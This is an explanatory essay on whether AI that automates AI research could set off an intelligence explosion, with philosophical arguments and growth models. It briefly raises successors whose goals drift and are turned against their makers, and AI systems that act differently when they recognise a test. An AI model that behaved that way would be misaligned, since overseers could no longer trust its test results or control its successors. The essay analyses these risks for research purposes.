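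| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

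The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Those who reviewed the work afterwards could see that some methods barely beat simple alternatives, and they noticed that comparisons were missing or that methods needed a lot of computing power, which earlier reviewers had overlooked. Six of the AI's ideas called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out those six doesn't change the result.

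Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the scores are weak evidence about what current systems would propose for pretraining or chip design. The reviewers' difficulty in judging ideas before they are tested is likely to last longer. In most cases their scores before the experiments had little correlation with their scores afterwards, and the AI's ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting once tested. A laboratory that used such ratings to choose among a million AI-written ideas would waste many of its experiments.

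Learning from real results is a possible remedy, but it can narrow the search. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) found that rewarding a model for how well its ideas performed in experiments improved its average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas. This is a particular problem for cross-field discovery, which depends on rare ideas that look unpromising to everyone else.

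### A steady source or a stock that runs out

AI research has borrowed important methods from other fields. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, drew on studies of the visual cortex. Diffusion models, a leading way to generate images, adapted mathematics from thermodynamics. Simulated annealing, the old method that outperformed AlphaChip in the San Diego tests, imitates the slow cooling of metal. But the Transformer came from within AI research, as did the 2022 correction to how developers divide their training compute. These examples don't show how much of the growth in algorithmic efficiency came from other fields.

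The literature published so far is finite. An AI that searched it well might find many overlooked methods within a few years, and would probably find the easiest and most valuable connections first. But new discoveries add to the literature, and each can be combined with everything already in it. Songyuan Teng, a researcher at Yale, raises the possibility that recombining existing ideas might crowd out fundamentally new ones. In that case, heavy searching could slow the discoveries that later searches would need.

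In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) worked out when combining ideas could support steady growth. He treats each combination as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. If very good draws are rare enough, the best result grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. For example, if the best of 1,000 combinations scores 7, the best of a million scores about 14 and the best of a trillion about 28. A research effort that grows by a fixed percentage each year would therefore produce smaller percentage gains each year.

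Combinations can make up for this because they multiply quickly. If each ingredient is either in or out of a recipe, one more ingredient doubles the number of recipes. In the simplest version of Jones's model, if the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated grows by 3% a year, so does the value of the best recipe. According to the essay on Weitzman, this assumes that researchers can sort through the recipes without using any resources and then use resources only on the promising ones. If every recipe needed its own experiment, progress would slow down.

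OpenAI presents its geometry result as a step towards AI that does creative research, especially on AI itself. A mathematician can check a proposed proof by reading it, but a method borrowed from another field to improve pretraining has to be tested by experiment, and a laboratory has enough chips to run only some of the experiments proposed.

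## Arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion could happen even in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, if each AI it built were much better than the last at choosing which experiments to run. Most of the arguments about whether this would happen are older than today's language models, and they depend on how much of one generation's ability carries over into designing the next.

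### What Good left out

I. J. Good made the original case in a short passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). As numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
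4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The third step follows from the first two. As the philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity*, if people designed the machine, and it can outdo the best that people can design, then it could design something better than itself.

Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumed the process can repeat. The fourth step needs more than repetition. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines improve forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. Or suppose every gain is 10%, but each takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, five generations take 31 years and produce a total gain of 61%.

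Faster thinking could shorten the steps. Chalmers credits the researcher Ray Solomonoff with an argument for a separate "speed explosion". If AI designers double computing speed every two years of their own working time, and they run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, chip factories couldn't produce new hardware that quickly.

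### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers restructured Good's argument so that critics could see which premise they had to deny. In his version, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" means one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
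3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so all three premises could be true without an explosion that compresses years of progress into months.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first build AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can produce geniuses just by getting better at reproduction. Copying a brain into software has a similar problem, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the algorithm and train for longer.

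The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument needs the same assumption. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since 49 successive gains of 10% would multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

The support for it is thin. Chalmers observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been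 more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and one early success is very little evidence about 49 generations in a row.

Chalmers avoids the second objection by replacing "intelligence" with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. The argument then matters only if the abilities people care about improve along with that one, and they might not. An AI could become excellent at writing kernels while remaining poor at choosing research problems.

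### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement takes. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, optimisation power should rise with its intelligence, and whether improvement speeds up then depends on recalcitrance.

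Suppose the AI becomes twice as intelligent and so supplies twice the effort. If recalcitrance hasn't changed, the AI now improves twice as fast, and its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance has also doubled, the AI improves no faster than before. Benthall (2017) says in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom overlooked this possibility. If recalcitrance has halved, the AI improves four times as fast. Bostrom used this last assumption in a model where intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months.

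According to Thorstad, Bostrom argued from the assumption that computing systems had doubled in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the effort wasn't constant, since keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom also pointed to quick gains from extra hardware, larger collections of text or a single clever insight. Thorstad accepts that quick gains from hardware and text are likely but sees no reason why they would last, and finds no evidence that a single insight would produce such gains.

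Benthall goes further and argues that recalcitrance must become prohibitive for prediction, which is part of almost any intelligent task. A system can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation, run faster than its hardware allows, or get new data except from the outside world. These limits are real, but they matter only if AI is near them. Benthall also treats a system's starting assumptions as impossible to improve intelligently, but developers improve something very similar whenever they test a new network design and keep it.

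### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI uses some of its thinking to improve itself, and the question is how much extra thinking it gets in return. The paper's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

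The chain reaction grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had alone multiplied by 1.0006 each round, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per round was the same in both cases, but the rounds would have been much shorter. Yudkowsky's explosion likewise requires an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing computers, before anyone builds a new chip factory.

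Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration and human evolution as evidence that the returns would be high. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further gains in intelligence don't seem to become exponentially harder. People then invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use these inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

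Yudkowsky admits that this account of evolution is grossly simplified and calls the size of the returns an open problem. Evolution works by blind variation, so its pace is a poor guide to what skilled engineers would find hard. The point about brains is stronger, because human history has never included that kind of reinvestment. It is a reason to expect faster growth than in the past, but it provides no estimate of how much faster.

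### Hanson and the many small advances

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that the ability to rewrite itself would matter so much to a system, which might be free to make any change and still be unable to find useful ones. He also argued that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the invention of writing and of scientific thinking should have set off the great accelerations in growth. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote didn't help farming much.

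Yudkowsky answered that population and output measure the wrong thing. If wolves evolve to hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy, the same land can end up with fewer wolves, even though evolution has produced a better hunter. Hanson replied that a theory with no usable connection to the historical record doesn't deserve much confidence. His complaint is fair, although AI research now offers more direct measures, such as algorithmic efficiency.

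In a later conversation summarised by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson expected intelligence to advance through many small improvements, as organisms and industries do. Examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind. The Transformer is a candidate, but GPT-2 was already a Transformer in 2019, so the roughly 700-fold gain in training efficiency since then came from other changes, presumably many smaller ones.

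Small advances can still add up to an explosion. Five hundred improvements of 0.5% each compound to a twelvefold gain, and a large AI workforce might find them quickly. Hanson's view counts more against a "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a big innovation and leaves the rest of the world behind, than against fast growth in general. As Yudkowsky notes, Hanson has himself predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in between a month and a year.

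### Chollet and the rest of the system

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain. He pointed out that a gifted child 10,000 years ago had no writing to learn from, and that the cleverest people alive today don't take over the world. He concluded that civilisation as a whole builds AI, and that a single AI couldn't build one more intelligent than itself, just as a single person couldn't. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

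Part of the dispute concerns the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Chollet took the theorem to rule out general intelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that "all possible problems" includes an enormous number with no pattern. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times, a sensible person bets on heads again, while a predictor that considers every sequence equally likely still gives even odds. The real world is full of patterns, so a method can be general enough to be very useful without working on every problem.

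Yudkowsky's main counterexample to the need for culture is AlphaGo Zero. It started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and surpassed everything people had learned about Go. But Go is an unusually easy case, because its rules define the entire environment and a computer can simulate it perfectly. By contrast, an AI researcher has to run experiments on real chips and wait for the results.

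Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real, but he expects improvements in one part of a system to make another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up AI progress only 50 times, because their experiments wouldn't keep pace. A fiftyfold speed-up would still fit four years of work into a month. Chollet would need to show that bottlenecks limit progress much more than that, not just that they exist.

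### Who would notice?

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes a speedup that nobody would witness as an explosion of intelligence. A society of software minds lives in a simulated world, and better hardware runs both the minds and their world 1,000 times faster. The minds would notice no change in their own lives, though the world outside would seem to slow down. People outside would see the minds speed up until nobody could follow them. Eventually the minds' activity might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does.

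Intelligence is also different from speed, and it may have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can improve on perfect play. Hutter's formal measure scores an agent between zero and one by how well it would achieve goals across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum, but finds an explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. The gains in training efficiency since 2019 suggest that algorithms have more room to improve than this implies, although developers used a growing stock of chips to find those gains.

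Outsiders can track progress in AI research without understanding what the minds are thinking, by recording how long the next system takes to build and how much training compute it needs. If ten years' worth of such gains arrived in one year, then however it felt to those minds, it would be an explosion in calendar time.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad's general complaint is that defenders of an intelligence explosion claim extraordinary growth, lasting until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but offer only suggestive evidence. Research in many fields also gets harder over time. Adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever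 works on them.

That is probably true, but the rate matters. Chips doubled in capability about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research effort needed rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. An AI workforce that doubled with every doubling of chip performance would grow much faster than the effort required. Duplicated work and the need for physical factories would hold that workforce back, so the comparison doesn't show that progress would accelerate. But the argument that ideas get harder to find is also inconclusive without numbers, which formal growth models try to supply.

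Thorstad also cites findings that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points means ten times better odds against the same opponent, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had already warned that the argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The useful measure here is how much faster a better system does AI research, which chess ratings don't show.

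Thorstad is right that nobody has justified the assumption of growth through many orders of magnitude, but a shorter explosion needs much less growth. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, and is possible under Amdahl's law as long as less than a tenth of the work stays at its old pace.

### Whether a system can trust its successor

Everyone in this debate has to assume that an AI able to build a better successor would build it. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, and notes that AI+ systems might decide that creating successors isn't in their interests. A successor with slightly different goals could use its greater ability against its maker. The maker can't rule this out by predicting everything the successor will do, because a successor that predictable would add little.

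One answer is to require a system to prove that a change to its code would be an improvement before making it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that works on a task while another part of it searches for such proofs. The search starts from axioms describing the machine's hardware, code, surroundings and goal. If the machine proves that a rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had built a Gödel machine and that the practical obstacles were large. One obstacle is that people can rarely prove in advance that a change will be useful, as no one could have proved that the Transformer would work so well.

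Löb's theorem creates a deeper obstacle. Suppose a machine acts only on proofs in a formal system T (a fixed set of axioms and rules) and is designing a smarter successor that also relies on T.

1. The machine can't foresee the successor's individual actions. It knows only that the successor will act when it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor in advance, the machine must prove that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
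3. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T already proves.
4. So T could give the machine its guarantee for every action only if T proved every action safe, including the dangerous ones. A system like that would be worthless.

The machine could still approve a successor that relied on a weaker formal system, because T can prove some weaker systems reliable. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation would lose reasoning power.

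None of this prevents a machine from improving itself if it accepts good evidence instead of proof. People trust new colleagues without proof, and AI developers keep a change if it passes their tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, likewise uses test scores in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required.

Tests can miss serious problems, though. If a successor gets through 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over a million tasks, that would mean about 3,000 serious failures. A more capable system will also do things that nobody thought to test, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Small risks also add up over generations. If each machine has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance that the goals survive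 49 generations is 61%.

More testing reduces the risk but lengthens each cycle of self-improvement. With six months of tests per generation, those 49 generations would take more than 24 years. A developer who skipped the tests would move much faster, and Chalmers thinks competition may push developers to ignore such constraints.

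## Growth models of AI that improves AI

When a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling will probably be harder to find. Growth models estimate both effects and calculate which is stronger. Most of those now applied to AI adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers rose enormously.

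### The Jones model

In this model, the speed of progress depends on how many people are doing research and on how far the field has already come:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how much research adds to it per year, L is research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice people repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is probably lower. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.

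The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as A rises. If β were 0, a team of constant size could raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the team can achieve by about 24%, and if β is 0.8, by about 43%. For any β above zero, the team's percentage growth keeps slowing as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

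Steady progress therefore needs a growing team, and the model shows how fast it must grow. The percentage growth rate of A is δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>, which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, this gives the returns to research effort:

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ/β

These are continuous growth rates, so r becomes an exponent when growth is expressed in yearly multiples. If research labour doubles every year, A grows each year by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, when r is 1.5, and by a factor of about 1.7 when r is 0.75.

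### Replacing people with AI

Now suppose AI can do all the research as well as people can. Research labour is then the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = CA. (This takes A to measure the efficiency of running models as well as training them, although the two need not improve at the same rate.) Substituting CA for L, as Ord does, gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = kA<sup>p</sup>, where k = δC<sup>λ</sup> and p = 1 + λ − β

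With a fixed stock of chips, k is constant, so percentage growth rises over time if the growth exponent p is above 1. This happens exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than 1.

Suppose A is tripling every year. If r is 1.5, research labour has to grow about 2.1-fold a year to sustain that rate. AI labour triples along with A, which is more than enough, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.75, labour has to grow about 4.3-fold a year, so tripling is too little and progress slows down.

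The table shows both cases, each starting at threefold growth a year with λ at 0.6. In the accelerating case β is 0.4, so p is 1.2, and in the fizzling case β is 0.8, so p is 0.8. "Pace" is the factor by which A would grow in a year if the growth rate at that moment continued.

| Years since start | Pace, r = 1.5 | A, r = 1.5 | Pace, r = 0.75 | A, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
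| 1 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 18 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 25 | 217 | 1.9 | 13 |
| 4 | 8,700 | 38,000 | 1.8 | 23 |
| 5 | – | – | 1.7 | 41 |

The accelerating case has no entry for year five because A reaches infinity after about 4.6 years, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. After one year the two cases are fairly close, at 3.5 and 2.7, so early data might not distinguish them.

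Extra chips speed up progress but don't change whether it accelerates or slows down over time. Doubling C raises k by 52% when λ is 0.6. In the accelerating case, progress then reaches infinity in 3.0 years instead of 4.6. In the fizzling case, progress starts faster but still slows down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and can become self-reinforcing before anyone notices a speed-up.

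Ord points out that this isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. It could be something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. But it is a lower bound only if labour is the only limit on research.

### Multiplying and adding feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the Jones model by drawing AI development as a diagram, with an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. Each arrow has an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add up the results for all the loops. Progress would accelerate if the total were above one.

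The baseline model has two loops. In the direct loop, the current level of A makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements.

Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.2, a 1% rise in A makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability adds 0.3% to the yearly improvement in algorithms. The core loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the total is 0.8 and progress fizzles out. If newer models are more useful to researchers, so that each 1% gain adds 0.5%, the core loop rises to 1.0 and the total to 1.2, and progress accelerates.

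In the standard model, which is a special case, the direct loop is 1 − β and the core loop is λ, so the total is p = 1 + λ − β.

Unlike the older philosophical arguments, this test has the same result on any scale of capability. If a new index moves twice as much for the same improvement, the elasticity leading into capability doubles and the one leading out of it halves, so their product stays the same. But the elasticities can change as AI improves, so a total above one today may not be above one next year.

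### When labour, compute or data is scarce

Scarce inputs limit how much AI can speed up its own improvement. Human labour is one such input if AI can do only part of the research. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the whole. If Amdahl's law applies and AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Making the AI a hundred times as fast at that half raises this only to 2.0, but having it do 90% of the work ten times as fast raises it to 5.3. Under these conditions, an AI that learns to do new parts of research speeds it up more than one that gets even better at writing code.

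Experimental compute could be a tighter constraint, because even a fully automated laboratory has to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine experimental compute and labour into a single measure of research effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is high, clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for instance by designing or choosing experiments better, whereas a low σ means that most ideas need tests that use a lot of compute, however good the researchers are.

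The table gives examples in which compute and labour have equal weight and experimental compute stays fixed.

| σ | Effort after a 100-fold rise in labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times | β below 0 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times | β below 0 |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit | λ/2 above β |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit | λ above β |

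When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can explode only if ideas get *easier* to find as A rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion. When σ is exactly 1, AI labour counts for only part of research effort. If that part is half, the earlier accelerating case fails the test, because half of 0.6 is 0.3, which is less than 0.4.

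These conditions describe the long run. A σ of 0.8 rules out an explosion to infinity, but research effort could rise up to 16-fold. If λ is 0.6, that would speed up progress about fivefold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

It is also unclear which input is scarce. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. If both the largest training run and the stock of research chips grow tenfold, this number doesn't change. Better algorithms don't raise it either, since they improve the experiments and the full-size run equally. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many, but this is a one-off gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. The choice between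 the two versions matters a lot because they lead to opposite conclusions about substitution when fitted to historical data.

Better training algorithms may do little to improve capabilities without suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues report disagreement about how serious this bottleneck is. Anson Ho and others have argued that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, which would ease the shortage, while Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering pretraining text seems to provide only a one-time gain, but AI might be able to keep producing new post-training tasks, which makes the post-training part of the bottleneck look easier to remove.

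### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The core loop requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that affect the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capabilities did not, if each further gain in narrow capability improved broad capabilities by less than the one before.

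The test for broad capabilities adds the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capabilities to A when A rises by 1% to the total strength of the loops. If the loops add up to 1.2 but this elasticity falls by 0.3% for every 1% rise in A, the result is 0.9. Algorithmic efficiency then accelerates because 1.2 is above 1, while growth in broad capabilities slows because 0.9 is below 1.

In reality the boundary would be less sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that a machine can easily check, such as mathematics and much of programming, while messier work falls behind. A narrow system could also discover a method that spreads the gains to other kinds of work, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use.

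Even narrow progress may come in spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>

AI can improve only A<sub>2</sub>, the efficiency of the second part. At first this part uses 90 of every 100 units of compute. If AI makes it ten times as efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to 19, so A rises 5.3-fold. By Amdahl's law, A can never rise more than tenfold, because the first part still needs its 10 units.

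The acceleration would end long before that. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, as in the accelerating case, the condition Cunningham and colleagues derive for acceleration holds only while the second part takes more than 87.5% of the compute. Its share drops to that level once the total compute needed falls to 80 units, by which time A has risen just 25%. After that, A keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate, unless AI learns to improve the first part too. Growth that would explode in under five years if AI could improve everything therefore accelerates only briefly when AI can't improve the part that accounts for 10% of the compute needed at the start.

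*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows for progress in spurts. Each advance speeds up the next until a line of research is nearly exhausted. Progress then slows, but a new architecture or theory can start another spurt.

### Money, chips and other laboratories

The models so far assume a fixed stock of chips. In practice, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can run through a whole economy or through a single company's revenue, and that the single-company loop is already operating.

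Economic loops can make a process accelerate when it would otherwise fizzle out. Suppose r is 0.75 and capability rises in proportion to effective compute. If each 1% gain in capability brings in 0.3% more money for training compute, this loop adds 0.3, for a total of 1.05. That is just above the threshold of 1, even without counting any extra chips for research. In principle, the loop from capability to money to training compute could accelerate by itself, without better algorithms.

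A feedback loop that depends on more hardware would be much slower than a software loop, because someone has to make the chips and build the data centres. Money is a constraint too. Laboratories currently fund most of their spending with outside investment, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as sales, and spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. Political opposition can also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

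Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of sectors that make each other more productive. For example, better software provides more AI labour for designing chips, and better chips provide more AI labour for improving software. In their model, growth is explosive, meaning its percentage rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

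In a simplified network with only software and chip design, the two sectors can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. If AI does all the research in both, this happens when their values of r add up to more than one. With r at 0.75 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither sector would accelerate alone, but together they would because the total is 1.15.

Partial automation can also matter. Over the long run, chip capability doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, which implies an r of roughly 5. If AI labour makes up 5% of chip research effort, chips contribute 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Adding the 0.75 from software brings the total to the threshold of one, and at 10% the total is 1.25. But this calculation assumes that each improved chip takes effect immediately, and past returns may not continue as chips approach physical limits.

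In a fuller simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if AI takes them over quickly enough. This condition is demanding, and the simulation can't be used to determine whether it will hold.

The slower loops may be more dependable. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements, but their order makes sense. Making more chips of an existing design doesn't require new ideas, so it matters less how hard new ideas are to find.

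Laboratories can also speed up one another's progress. Suppose that each of three laboratories gains 0.7 units of further improvement from one unit of its own progress, and 0.2 from one unit at each of the other two. None could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. If all three advance by one unit together, each gains 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 units, so the group accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes this point in general form. Estimates from a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

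### Limits to parallel research

The Jones model accounts for duplicated effort with an exponent, λ, that stays the same however much labour is added. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With a λ of 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 63 times as fast, so a year of progress would take less than six days. A millionfold increase would cut that to a little over two hours. Neither figure is believable, because some training runs last three months.

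Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much research effort a project can use at once. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator could allow more testing in parallel. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and assumes that effective research effort equals the smaller of the available effort and the amount that these tools can organise.

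The growth of this ceiling then matters as much as the growth of the workforce. In the accelerating case, r is 1.5 and AI labour doubles whenever A doubles. Suppose the ceiling is already limiting research when A is tripling every year:

- If the ceiling also at least doubles with each doubling of A, the standard result holds, and the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years.
- If it rises by 74%, progress still explodes, but the model takes about 11 years to reach infinity.
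- If it rises by 59%, A goes on tripling every year without accelerating, and with any smaller rise progress slows down.

In Trammell's model, progress still fizzles if r is below 1, so historical estimates of r remain useful. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that progress would explode.

AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. Many computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI systems should coordinate well, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit.

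Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human ones. They could also make each AI researcher better at choosing experiments, which would speed up progress without enlarging the workforce.

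The time needed to build each successor sets another limit on growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* assumes that an advance can contribute to the next one only after it reaches a finished successor. If each gain leads to a further gain 1.5 times as large and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an initial gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, even with unlimited research effort. Only a shorter cycle or a larger multiplier would raise that limit.

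Hardly anyone has measured how far AI research can run in parallel. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. At some point additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see how far that point moves.

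## When a growth model predicts infinity

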